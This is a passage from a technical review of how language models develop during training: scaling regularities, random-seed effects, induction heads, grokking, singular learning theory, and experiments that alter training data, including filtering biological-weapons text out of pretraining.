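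Other behaviours have received less attention. Biderman and colleagues write that predicting loss is routine, but predicting bias, robustness and behaviour that matters for safety remains a challenge. There has been more progress on predicting memorisation. They cite work in which a model's partly trained checkpoints were better predictors of what it would finally memorise than smaller, fully trained models were.

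### The edge of stability

Another regularity concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian). To see why it matters, take the loss *cw*²/2, with one weight *w* and a constant curvature *c*. The gradient is *cw*, so a step with learning rate *r* gives

new *w* = *w* − *rcw* = (1 − *rc*)*w*

If *c* is below 2/*r*, *w* shrinks towards the minimum at zero, but above that limit every step overshoots and leaves *w* further from zero on the other side. With *r* = 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies *w* by −0.9, so the oscillation dies away. At 210, each step multiplies it by −1.1, so *w* grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

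According to Simon and colleagues, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that real networks rise to this limit, although the calculation suggests that training should stay well below it. They trained three architectures on small photographs, using all the training images for every step. The sharpness climbed to about 2/*r*, then hovered there while the networks continued to learn. The pattern held at different learning rates, so at a learning rate of *r* = 0.02 the sharpness would settle near 100.

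The networks avoid diverging because their curvature changes as the weights move. A loss of *uv*²/2 shows how this can happen. The curvature along *v* is *u*, so if *u* exceeds the limit of 2/*r*, *v* swings back and forth by growing amounts. But the gradient for *u* is *v*²/2, so larger swings push *u* down more strongly until it falls below the limit and the swings fade. In a real network the sharpness then tends to rise again, which keeps it near the limit.

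Simon and colleagues describe a more exact theory from 2025, which models training as smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature. Its predictions closely match the paths of real networks under several optimisers. The learning rate therefore affects which solution training reaches as well as how fast it gets there. The theory is less complete for training on small random batches, and nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic nonlinear networks.

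### Reusing settings from small models

The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, and searching for it on a large model takes a lot of compute. At the start of training, the weights are random and their contributions partly cancel, so the sum of a unit's weighted inputs grows only as the square root of the number of inputs. A training step moves the weights in a coordinated way, so its effect on the sum grows in proportion to the number of inputs. For example, if every input is 1 and a step raises every weight by 0.001, the sum changes by 1 in a unit with 1,000 inputs and by 4 in a unit with 4,000. A learning rate that suits the narrow network is therefore too large for the wide one.

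Maximal update parameterisation (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, corrects for this by specifying how the starting weights, learning rates and output scale should change with width. With the Adam optimiser, for example, it makes the learning rate for hidden layers proportional to one over the width. The rate in the wider network above is then a quarter as large, and both units change by 1. μP also scales the output down in proportion to the width, which keeps the network in the rich regime.

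With these corrections, a training step has about the same effect on the activations at any width, so the best base learning rate stays nearly constant. Developers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues show this for transformers trained on Wikipedia text. They add that the theory assumes extremely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. Researchers have since extended the approach to depth.

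Alternatively, developers can measure how the best settings change and extrapolate. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted a formula to models of up to about 1 billion parameters, in which the best learning rate is proportional to *N*^−0.417 × *D*^0.086. With *D* fixed, a model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs a learning rate about 62% lower. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model outside the fit, the predictions differed from the estimated best learning rate by 28% on average and from the best batch size by 10%. Earlier studies found exponents for model size from −0.36 to −0.71, so one team's formula may not suit another team's training setup. But larger models are less sensitive to their settings, so a moderate error may do little harm.

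### What changes with the random seed

Most scaling studies train only one model at each size, so some of their results could be due to chance. To check this, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new versions of the open Pythia language models for *PolyPythias*. With the originals, this gave ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

Average accuracy varied little between seeds, and the models' representations of parts of speech and other linguistic properties developed similarly during training. Their individual answers varied more. Agreement between models with different seeds was about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in their loss.

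*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five random seeds at each size. The models became more alike while they learned how common each word is, then less alike as they began to use context. After about 2,000 steps the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Loss fell throughout, so models can all improve while disagreeing more. The models agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the", and on rare words they ended further apart than before training.

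The random seed still affects results in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when the models differed only in their starting weights. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), training 3-billion-parameter models on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text raised the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points across all three seeds. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have made the bracket training look either harmful or helpful on that test.

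Variation between random seeds can be extreme near the model size at which an ability first appears. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that seemed to arrive suddenly above a certain model size. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring and would disappear with a continuous measure. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue that both sides overlooked the effect of the seed.

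Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into one cluster that could do the task and another that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%. If the share of successes rises from 40% to 60%, the mean score rises only from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. Someone who trains one model at each size would probably see a sudden jump in performance.

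The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation. But there was also a real minimum size, because models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were.

Researchers found a similar split in a language model. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with random weights, then trained 80 versions on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some versions scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter versions learned the format. Loss on the training text did not split this way. This is weaker evidence about models trained from scratch, since the 80 versions shared most of their starting weights,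 and they differed mainly in whether they had learned the format, not in knowledge.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pythia models trained from scratch learned to continue a repeated sequence at times that varied randomly between seeds. All ten seeds at 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. When the researchers copied attention patterns from just after the sudden improvement into the preceding checkpoint, that checkpoint could do the task too. The slow part therefore seems to be learning which earlier tokens to attend to. To forecast an ability of this kind, a developer needs to estimate both the chance that a run will acquire it and how well a successful run will perform.

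### Prediction without explanation

Biderman and colleagues warn that a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without showing what causes it. The Chinchilla formula estimates how much a larger corpus will lower the loss, but it doesn't show what the model learns from the extra text or which documents matter. It also gives no reason to expect the same exponents with a different corpus or architecture. The 2/*r* limit is better understood, because the calculation shows why it exists and how it changes with the learning rate.

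Averages can also hide how individual skills develop. A model's total loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns thousands of skills abruptly, each at a different time. Biderman and colleagues cite work from 2026 that found such abrupt gains by splitting the loss by type of example. Averaging over seeds can mislead in the same way. In the addition example, the mean score is 54%, but no run scores near that.

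## Following a model through its training

A final loss or benchmark score describes only the end of a training run. To find out how a model got there, researchers run the same tests on checkpoints saved along the way. They can then see when a skill appears and compare the network's internal workings just before and after. Biderman and colleagues add that developers who notice a model starting to memorise sensitive text can change the data before the run ends.

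### Models released with their checkpoints

Much of this research uses Pythia, a family of language models from the non-profit group EleutherAI. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The training data are public and their order is known, so researchers can look up what a model had been trained on before its behaviour changed.

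Olmo 3 has checkpoints from midtraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so researchers can also use it to study how the later stages change a model.

Even these suites can miss fast changes. Pythia models train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so after step 1,000, consecutive checkpoints are more than 2 billion tokens apart. The best-known abrupt change in language models spans only slightly more tokens than that.

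### Induction heads

Language models are good at continuing patterns that occurred earlier in the same text. In a story about the Dursleys, the tokenizer may split the name into "D", "urs" and "leys". When "D" and "urs" come up again, the model should predict "leys", even if the name never appeared in its training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a circuit that does this in two steps:

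1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at the first "leys" now carries the information that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer attends to positions that follow an earlier "urs". It finds the first "leys" and raises the score of "leys" as the next token.

The rule works for any tokens, so researchers can detect these heads simply by feeding the model a random string of tokens followed by a copy of it. During the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and makes that token more likely. The head's "prefix-matching score" measures how strongly it attends to that token.

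Olsson and colleagues studied how much of in-context learning this circuit explains. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting better as it processes more of a text, and measured it as the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Across 34 transformers, this gap grew abruptly. It was below 0.15 before about 2.5 billion tokens of training and reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, which means that the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The gap then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, when the loss curve also had a visible bump. None of this happened in one-layer models, where no head can use an earlier head's output.

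The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at predicting the "leys" in "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To test the link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. They replaced each key with a blend of a token's own key and the key before it:

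new key at position *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

The network learns *s*, a number between 0 and 1. This change lets a single head find the token that followed an earlier "urs" without a previous-token head. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This is much better evidence than the shared timing. Still, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, it shows only that induction heads are a minimal mechanism for the improvement, and larger models may have others.

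They also removed heads from fully trained models. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. They did not try this on their largest models, for which they had only 15 checkpoints each. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, but a model with 3 billion still did better.

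Researchers later questioned whether induction heads are also behind few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Other heads, called function-vector heads, represent which task the examples call for, such as naming a country's capital. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, cite the finding of *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) that these heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot tasks. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that induction heads mattered more for predicting later tokens in ordinary text, in transformers that gain layers during training or use the same layers repeatedly. Which type of head matters more therefore depends on the kind of in-context learning researchers measure. Function-vector heads may also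 develop out of induction heads, since some heads seem to change from one type to the other during training.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) developed some theory of when the circuit should form, using a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of weight space, and found that only three of these account for the induction head. The time until the circuit forms grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the input length should roughly quadruple the wait.

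### Grokking

According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), researchers first described grokking, or delayed generalisation, in 2022 in a two-layer transformer that learned modular addition. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with 12 numbers, 9 + 5 = 2. The network trains on some of the possible pairs, and researchers test it on the rest. It soon gets every training pair right but does badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. Much later, its test accuracy jumps to nearly 100%. Researchers soon found grokking in other kinds of network too, although some had suspected that it only happened in transformers.

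Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that small transformers arrive at. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds by rotating. On a 12-number clock, each unit is a turn of 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2. The network represents the angles by their sines and cosines and combines them with identities such as

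cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the sum. The right answer, 2, scores cos 0° = 1, but its neighbour 3 scores nearly as high, with cos 30° = 0.87. The network separates them by using several circles, each with a different angle per unit. On a circle with 150° per unit, 2 still scores 1 but 3 scores −0.87. Across the two circles, the right answer's scores add up to 2 and its neighbour's add up to 0.

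Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track its growth in earlier checkpoints with two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the part of the output that comes from the circles the finished network uses, so it falls as the circuit improves, even while memorised answers make the full output less accurate. Excluded loss removes that part and tests the rest on the training pairs, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit instead of memorised answers.

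The measures showed three phases of training. The network first memorised the training pairs. It then built the circuit, and both measures changed gradually while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Finally it lost the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero. This favours the circuit because it fits the data with smaller weights than memorisation does.

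This explains the jump very well, but only in hindsight, because nobody can calculate either measure without first knowing the finished circuit. In grokking, the training loss is already low when the circuit forms, whereas in the plateaus of deep linear networks it stays high until the network learns the next pattern.

### The order in which language models learn

Researchers can compare the predictions of models trained on ordinary text with simple statistics of that text. The simplest is how common each word is, whatever came before it. The next is how often each word follows a given word, as "Francisco" follows "San". *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured how far the predictions of several models were from these statistics during training. The predictions first approached the single-word frequencies, then the word-pair frequencies, and finally moved away from both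 as the models used more context.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes five 117-million-parameter models trained from different random seeds. As training progressed, their predictions matched longer and longer sequences, up to at least five tokens. This shared order helps explain why the models that Fehlauer and colleagues trained from different seeds became more alike at first.

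Learning a statistic and recognising when to use it can happen at different times. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested Pythia on artificial text that followed only the single-token or token-pair frequencies of its training data. By step 1,000 of training, the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions on the single-token text improved somewhat as it read further into the text. This improvement appeared on the token-pair text only after step 8,000.

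This order roughly matches that of deep linear networks, which learn the strongest patterns first. A simpler explanation is that a model needs no context to predict common words and only the current token to predict pairs, whereas longer patterns require attention heads that bring in the right information. None of these studies distinguishes between the two explanations.

As mentioned earlier, a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt gains in individual skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding them. A simpler way is to track the loss on each example separately and group the examples that improve at the same time. This fails when an example needs several skills that the model learns at different times. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore divide each change in an example's loss among the directions in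 which the weights moved. For a direction *b*,

change in loss due to *b* ≈ (slope of the example's loss along *b*) × (movement of the weights along *b*)

If the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.1, moving them in this direction lowered the loss by 0.2. The method also corrects for curvature, and it uses directions in which the loss curves most sharply at each checkpoint.

The researchers first tried the method on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the data by total loss recovered only the position of each digit in the answer, while grouping it by direction also revealed the digits that depended on carrying, as in 128 + 305. They found interpretable groups in English text too. The arithmetic result is more convincing because the researchers knew in advance which sums involved carrying. In English, they had to work out from the examples what skill a group might share,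 and two skills may improve together by coincidence.

Some internal structure does develop smoothly. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor keeps track of how likely each state is, and a linear readout can approximately recover these probabilities from the network's activations. In 16 runs of 10 million steps, the readout's error and the network's prediction error both fell gradually, roughly as power laws. In one run of 100 million steps, the readout later got slightly worse, perhaps because the network was approaching a solution slightly different from the ideal one.

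### Singular learning theory

In most of these studies, researchers knew what they were looking for, such as a type of attention head or a known algorithm. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a more general measure, the local learning coefficient, which describes how tightly the data constrain the weights around a trained solution. This measure might reveal changes in a network's internal structure even when nobody knows what to look for.

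Consider all nearby weight settings whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the trained network's loss. As ε gets smaller, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

volume ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the local learning coefficient. (The exact formula can include a logarithmic factor.) A few losses with a single weight *x*, all with their minimum at zero, show what λ measures:

| Loss | Allowed distance from zero at ε = 0.0001 | Allowed distance at ε = 0.00000001 | λ |
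|---|---|---|---|
| *x*² | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1/2 |
| *x*⁴ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1/4 |
| Does not depend on *x* | Any | Any | 0 |

If the loss is *x*², making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller makes the allowed range of *x* 100 times smaller. Since 100 is 10,000 to the power 1/2, the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is *x*⁴, the range becomes only 10 times smaller, which is 10,000 to the power 1/4, so the coefficient is 1/4. The coefficient is lower when the loss is flatter near its minimum.

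With several weights, λ also depends on how they combine. The model *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ from the first section has loss (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)². The data fix the sum of its weights at 2 but not their difference, so λ is 1/2. If the data fixed both weights, λ would be 1. In general, λ is *d*/2 when the data fully determine all *d* weights, and lower when they leave any freedom.

The theory also predicts which solutions learning should prefer. It concerns Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability. With *n* training examples, the most probable region is approximately the one with the lowest value of

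*n* × loss + λ × ln *n*

This quantity is called the free energy. If two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower λ. If a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one but a λ lower by 10, the simple one is favoured until there are about 9,100 examples, and then the complex one is. A switch like this would look like a sudden change in behaviour. But gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, and *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the correspondence between them as a hypothesis.

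Wang and Murfet tested the prediction on small transformers that judged whether parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. They added strings that they expected to raise λ for the nesting solution only. Measurements confirmed this, and all 100 networks they then trained learned to count. A different set of added strings made nesting more common, as intended, and average accuracy on the left-out type of string rose from 31% to 50%. However, λ did not change as they had expected in this case. It fell for both solutions, and more for nesting.

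### Estimating the coefficient

No one can measure the volume directly in a network with many weights, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, a program repeatedly takes a small gradient step and adds random noise, while an extra term pulls the weights back towards where they started. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the formula:

estimated λ = *nβ* × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained weights)

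Here *n* is the number of examples and β is an inverse temperature. A higher *nβ* keeps the samples closer to the minimum. If *nβ* is 10,000 and the pull is negligible, the samples have an average loss of 0.00005 when the loss is *x*² and 0.000025 when it is *x*⁴. The estimates are then 0.5 and 0.25, which are the correct values.

Researchers can check the sampler on deep linear networks, because formulas give the exact coefficient for them. *From Global to Local* (2025) builds a benchmark from these networks. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) found that the estimated coefficients for products of two matrices followed the expected curve but were about 13% too low.

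Estimates for polynomials were also too low, perhaps because high powers of numbers between −1 and 1 are close to zero. The data then constrain the corresponding weights so weakly that the constraint barely affects the sampler. This explanation is more likely than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different polynomials can give the same outputs on a limited range of inputs, which is impossible if that range is a whole interval.

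In small transformers, estimates of λ have matched what researchers found by other means. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ in a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. Changes in its trend divided training into stages in which the model learned word pairs, then learned longer phrases, then formed previous-token heads and finally formed induction heads. λ showed when each stage began and ended, but the researchers needed other tests to find out what the model had learned in it.

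The theory has been less successful at predicting timing. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition with 53 numbers, and 168 of them grokked. The time they took to grok was only weakly related to the estimated change in free energy.

In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun tested the idea on a much larger model, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied the task of closing nested brackets and, without using the theory, first identified a circuit of 26 components among the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. They then measured how tightly each component's weights were constrained at all 154 checkpoints, and compared this with how much the model's predictions changed when they removed the component.

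The usual sampler did not work at this scale. It moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples did not describe the neighbourhood of the trained solution. A pull towards that solution strong enough to prevent this determined the estimate by itself. Ji and colleagues therefore kept only samples that preserved the predictions. Among these, the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and the correction for any non-quadratic shape was only about 0.03% of the estimate. The estimate was in effect a count of the directions in which the loss curved more sharply than some threshold, and it kept growing as the threshold fell. It contained very little information about flatter directions, such as those in which the loss grows like *x*⁴, which distinguish the theory from ordinary measurements of curvature.

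In the final model, more important components tended to have higher coefficients. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, but it fell to 0.16 when the brackets came from natural text. During training, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. The correlation with the typical importance of all components was almost as high (0.50), so most of this correlation reflects a trend across the whole model.

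The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in importance among the 118 components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 among the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component can grow stronger along directions that the data already constrain. For now, the count is therefore a poor guide to when a known circuit becomes important.

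### Testing whether one change causes another

Two changes that happen together may both result from a third. Olsson and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the layers of a transformer learn to work together in that narrow window, which would allow induction heads and several other mechanisms to form at once. Even if one change comes first, it may not cause the other, because it may simply need less training. Removing a component from a finished model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, not that the component's formation caused the ability to develop. To test whether it did, researchers have to prevent, delay or speed up one change during training and see what happens to the other.

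Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. Some of its heads come to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These heads formed abruptly, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To test the connection, the researchers changed the loss:

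new loss = ordinary loss + *c* × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive *c* suppresses this kind of attention and a negative *c* promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. Higher scores are better, and guessing would score about 0.5 on the grammar test.

| Attention to related words | Loss on missing words | Grammar test | Score after fine-tuning on other language tasks |
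|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the attention pattern was suppressed throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar did not occur, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for it. Observing ordinary runs could not have shown this, because those with a stronger pattern did not have better abilities. However, the suppressed model still did far better than guessing at grammar. It also did worse on the other tasks, so the penalty probably caused some general damage.

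Strengthening the pattern did not improve the model's grammar and made the model worse in other ways. Chen and colleagues think the pattern competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns at around 6,000 steps if they suppress the pattern. That competition may be why briefly suppressing the pattern helped slightly, though the advantage faded in longer runs. Ending the suppression while the model was learning the other strategy produced the worst models.

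Repetition in the training text drives the formation of induction heads, and researchers can also control when the heads form. Wang and Murfet, using the same 3-million-parameter model as Hoogland and colleagues, identified the training tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, which were mostly repetitions of earlier pairs. They then trained new models with different weights on these tokens in the loss. With zero weight, induction heads almost never formed. With double or fourfold weight, they formed earlier, and models with fourfold weight often had three heads instead of one or two.

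Şahin and colleagues used a similar method to test whether few-shot learning depends on this circuit. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token it could have predicted by copying what followed the preceding token earlier in the text. This removed 31.7% of the tokens, which helps explain why learning to copy makes such a visible bump in an ordinary loss curve. They call the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once.

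HAPAX greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so the difference came from which tokens were left out. Of the ordinary model's 128 attention heads, 12 had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the HAPAX model. The sudden improvement in Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning also disappeared.

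The HAPAX model still developed few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that require producing something new, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%. The ordinary model got some answers right by copying, because the right answer sometimes appeared among the examples in the prompt. When the researchers excluded these cases, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the HAPAX model 22.1%. Few-shot learning appeared at about the same time in both models. Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, so they do not seem to need the usual burst of induction heads first.

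The main comparison used a single random seed, although runs with two other seeds and a larger pair of models gave similar results. Both models did poorly on many of the tasks, so more demanding kinds of few-shot learning may develop differently. HAPAX also left some copying intact, so the researchers tried a stricter version that ignored 52.5% of the tokens, including near-repetitions, and reduced accuracy on repeated sequences by 89%. When the prompts excluded the answers, this model still beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they clearly differed, so the remaining copying probably doesn't explain the result.

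## Experiments that change the training data

HAPAX changed which tokens counted towards the loss, but researchers can also change the text itself. They train two models with the same architecture, objective and learning rule on datasets that differ in one respect. If the models differ by more than a change of random seed would explain, the data caused the difference.

Choosing the comparison is the hard part. Deleting examples also shrinks the dataset, so careful researchers replace them with similar examples that lack the property under study. Even then, the result applies to one training recipe at one scale. It doesn't show what the network computes, and the same examples may have a different effect in another mixture of data.

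Pretraining a model twice takes a lot of compute, but researchers can start from a checkpoint and repeat only the last part. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) reran the last 7% or 21% of pretraining after changing most masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones. The retrained models scored lower on a test of gender bias.

### A grammatical rule or a shortcut

To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A shortcut that moves the first auxiliary would give "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In many sentences, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the main clause's auxiliary comes first, so the rule and the shortcut produce the same question.

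In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers only on questions where a grammatical rule and a shortcut agree, then tested them on sentences where the two differ. On this test, a model that follows the rule scores 100% and a model that takes the shortcut scores 0%.

The researchers kept the questions the same and varied a second task, in which the model copies a statement. One training set had no copying, and another had statements with extra clauses at the end. A third had centre-embedded statements, in which a clause interrupts the main one, as "who doesn't sing" does above. They trained models from 50 random seeds on each set.

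Every model was perfect on new sentences of the kind it was trained on. Most models trained with centre-embedded statements learned the grammatical rule, but none of those trained without them did. The set with clauses at the end is the important control, because it shows that training on copying alone does not help.

Qin and colleagues explain that when clauses come at the end, a verb is usually next to its subject, so a model can rely on pairs of neighbouring words. An embedded clause separates the two by a varying distance, so tracking the sentence's tree structure becomes more efficient. The results fit this explanation, but they don't show that the successful models represent a tree internally.

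When the training set mixed both kinds of statement, the outcome depended on the random seed. In some runs, accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences swung up and down while the training loss stayed steady. The researchers measured these swings by the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, so a run that alternated between 20% and 80% would score 0.6. All the stable runs ended near 100% or 0%, so those models had learned either the rule or the shortcut.

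Models memorised individual patterns when the training data contained few distinct sentence structures, and learned a general rule when it contained many. Training was unstable when the number of structures was in between.

### Planting text to measure memorisation

A language model may reproduce a sentence because it occurred often in the training data or because it is easy to predict. Researchers can separate these causes by planting text at random and controlling how often it appears.

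In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with additions, including book passages, artificial biographies and benchmark questions. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The items with zero copies show how well a model does on comparable text it was not trained on. The additions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not harm the models' general abilities.

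With 16 copies of a biography in its 100-billion-token training set, the 8-billion-parameter model could fill in a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained most of the others. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. Larger models memorised text after fewer repetitions, but for a given number of copies, models memorised less when they trained on the larger corpus.

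Forgetting may explain that dilution, since copies in a longer run are further apart. To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, adding the text during only one half or one quarter of training. Text added only in the first quarter was not measurably memorized by the end. Text added only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run. They therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

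Planting a single copy of a benchmark's questions in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on those questions in three benchmarks, but accuracy on unseen questions from the same benchmarks hardly improved. On WinoGrande, models even did worse on planted questions than on unseen ones if the format had changed. Models could use what they learned from biographies more flexibly. The larger model got better at answering from the name alone when the researchers planted many paraphrases of a biography instead of exact copies.

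The strong effect of timing seems to contradict an earlier result. In 2023, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues concluded that a passage's position in the training data did not affect the chance that a Pythia model would memorise it. Memorised passages were scattered through training as if every passage had the same chance of being memorised, a pattern called a Poisson process.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a trace of training order in the same family of models while developing a test of whether one model derives from another. Their method takes a sample of the original model's training examples and correlates two rankings, one by when each example occurred in training and one by the probability the suspect model assigns it. Models derived from the original tend to assign higher probability to later examples.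 The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the correlation had a p-value of around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six. As a control, they tested a Pythia model trained separately on data in a different order, and its correlation was close to zero.

The difference probably comes from what the two teams measured. The earlier study counted passages that a model could reproduce exactly, whereas Kuditipudi and colleagues measured small shifts in probability over many examples. A rank correlation of only 0.02 is too weak to detect in any single passage, but across 100,000 examples it would arise by chance less than once in a billion tests. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a newer paper with the same lead author as the Pythia study, accepts that later training data influences a model more.

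### Leaving a topic out of pretraining

Developers may be able to keep a model from learning particular facts by removing the documents that contain them from its training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full pretraining corpus and others on the same corpus with text related to biological weapons filtered out. The models trained on the filtered corpus knew much less about the topic but did as well as the others on unrelated tests.

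The team then tried to undo the effect by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by post-training methods. A likely reason is that post-training mostly suppresses knowledge the weights still contain, so a little fine-tuning brings it back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the material from the beginning.

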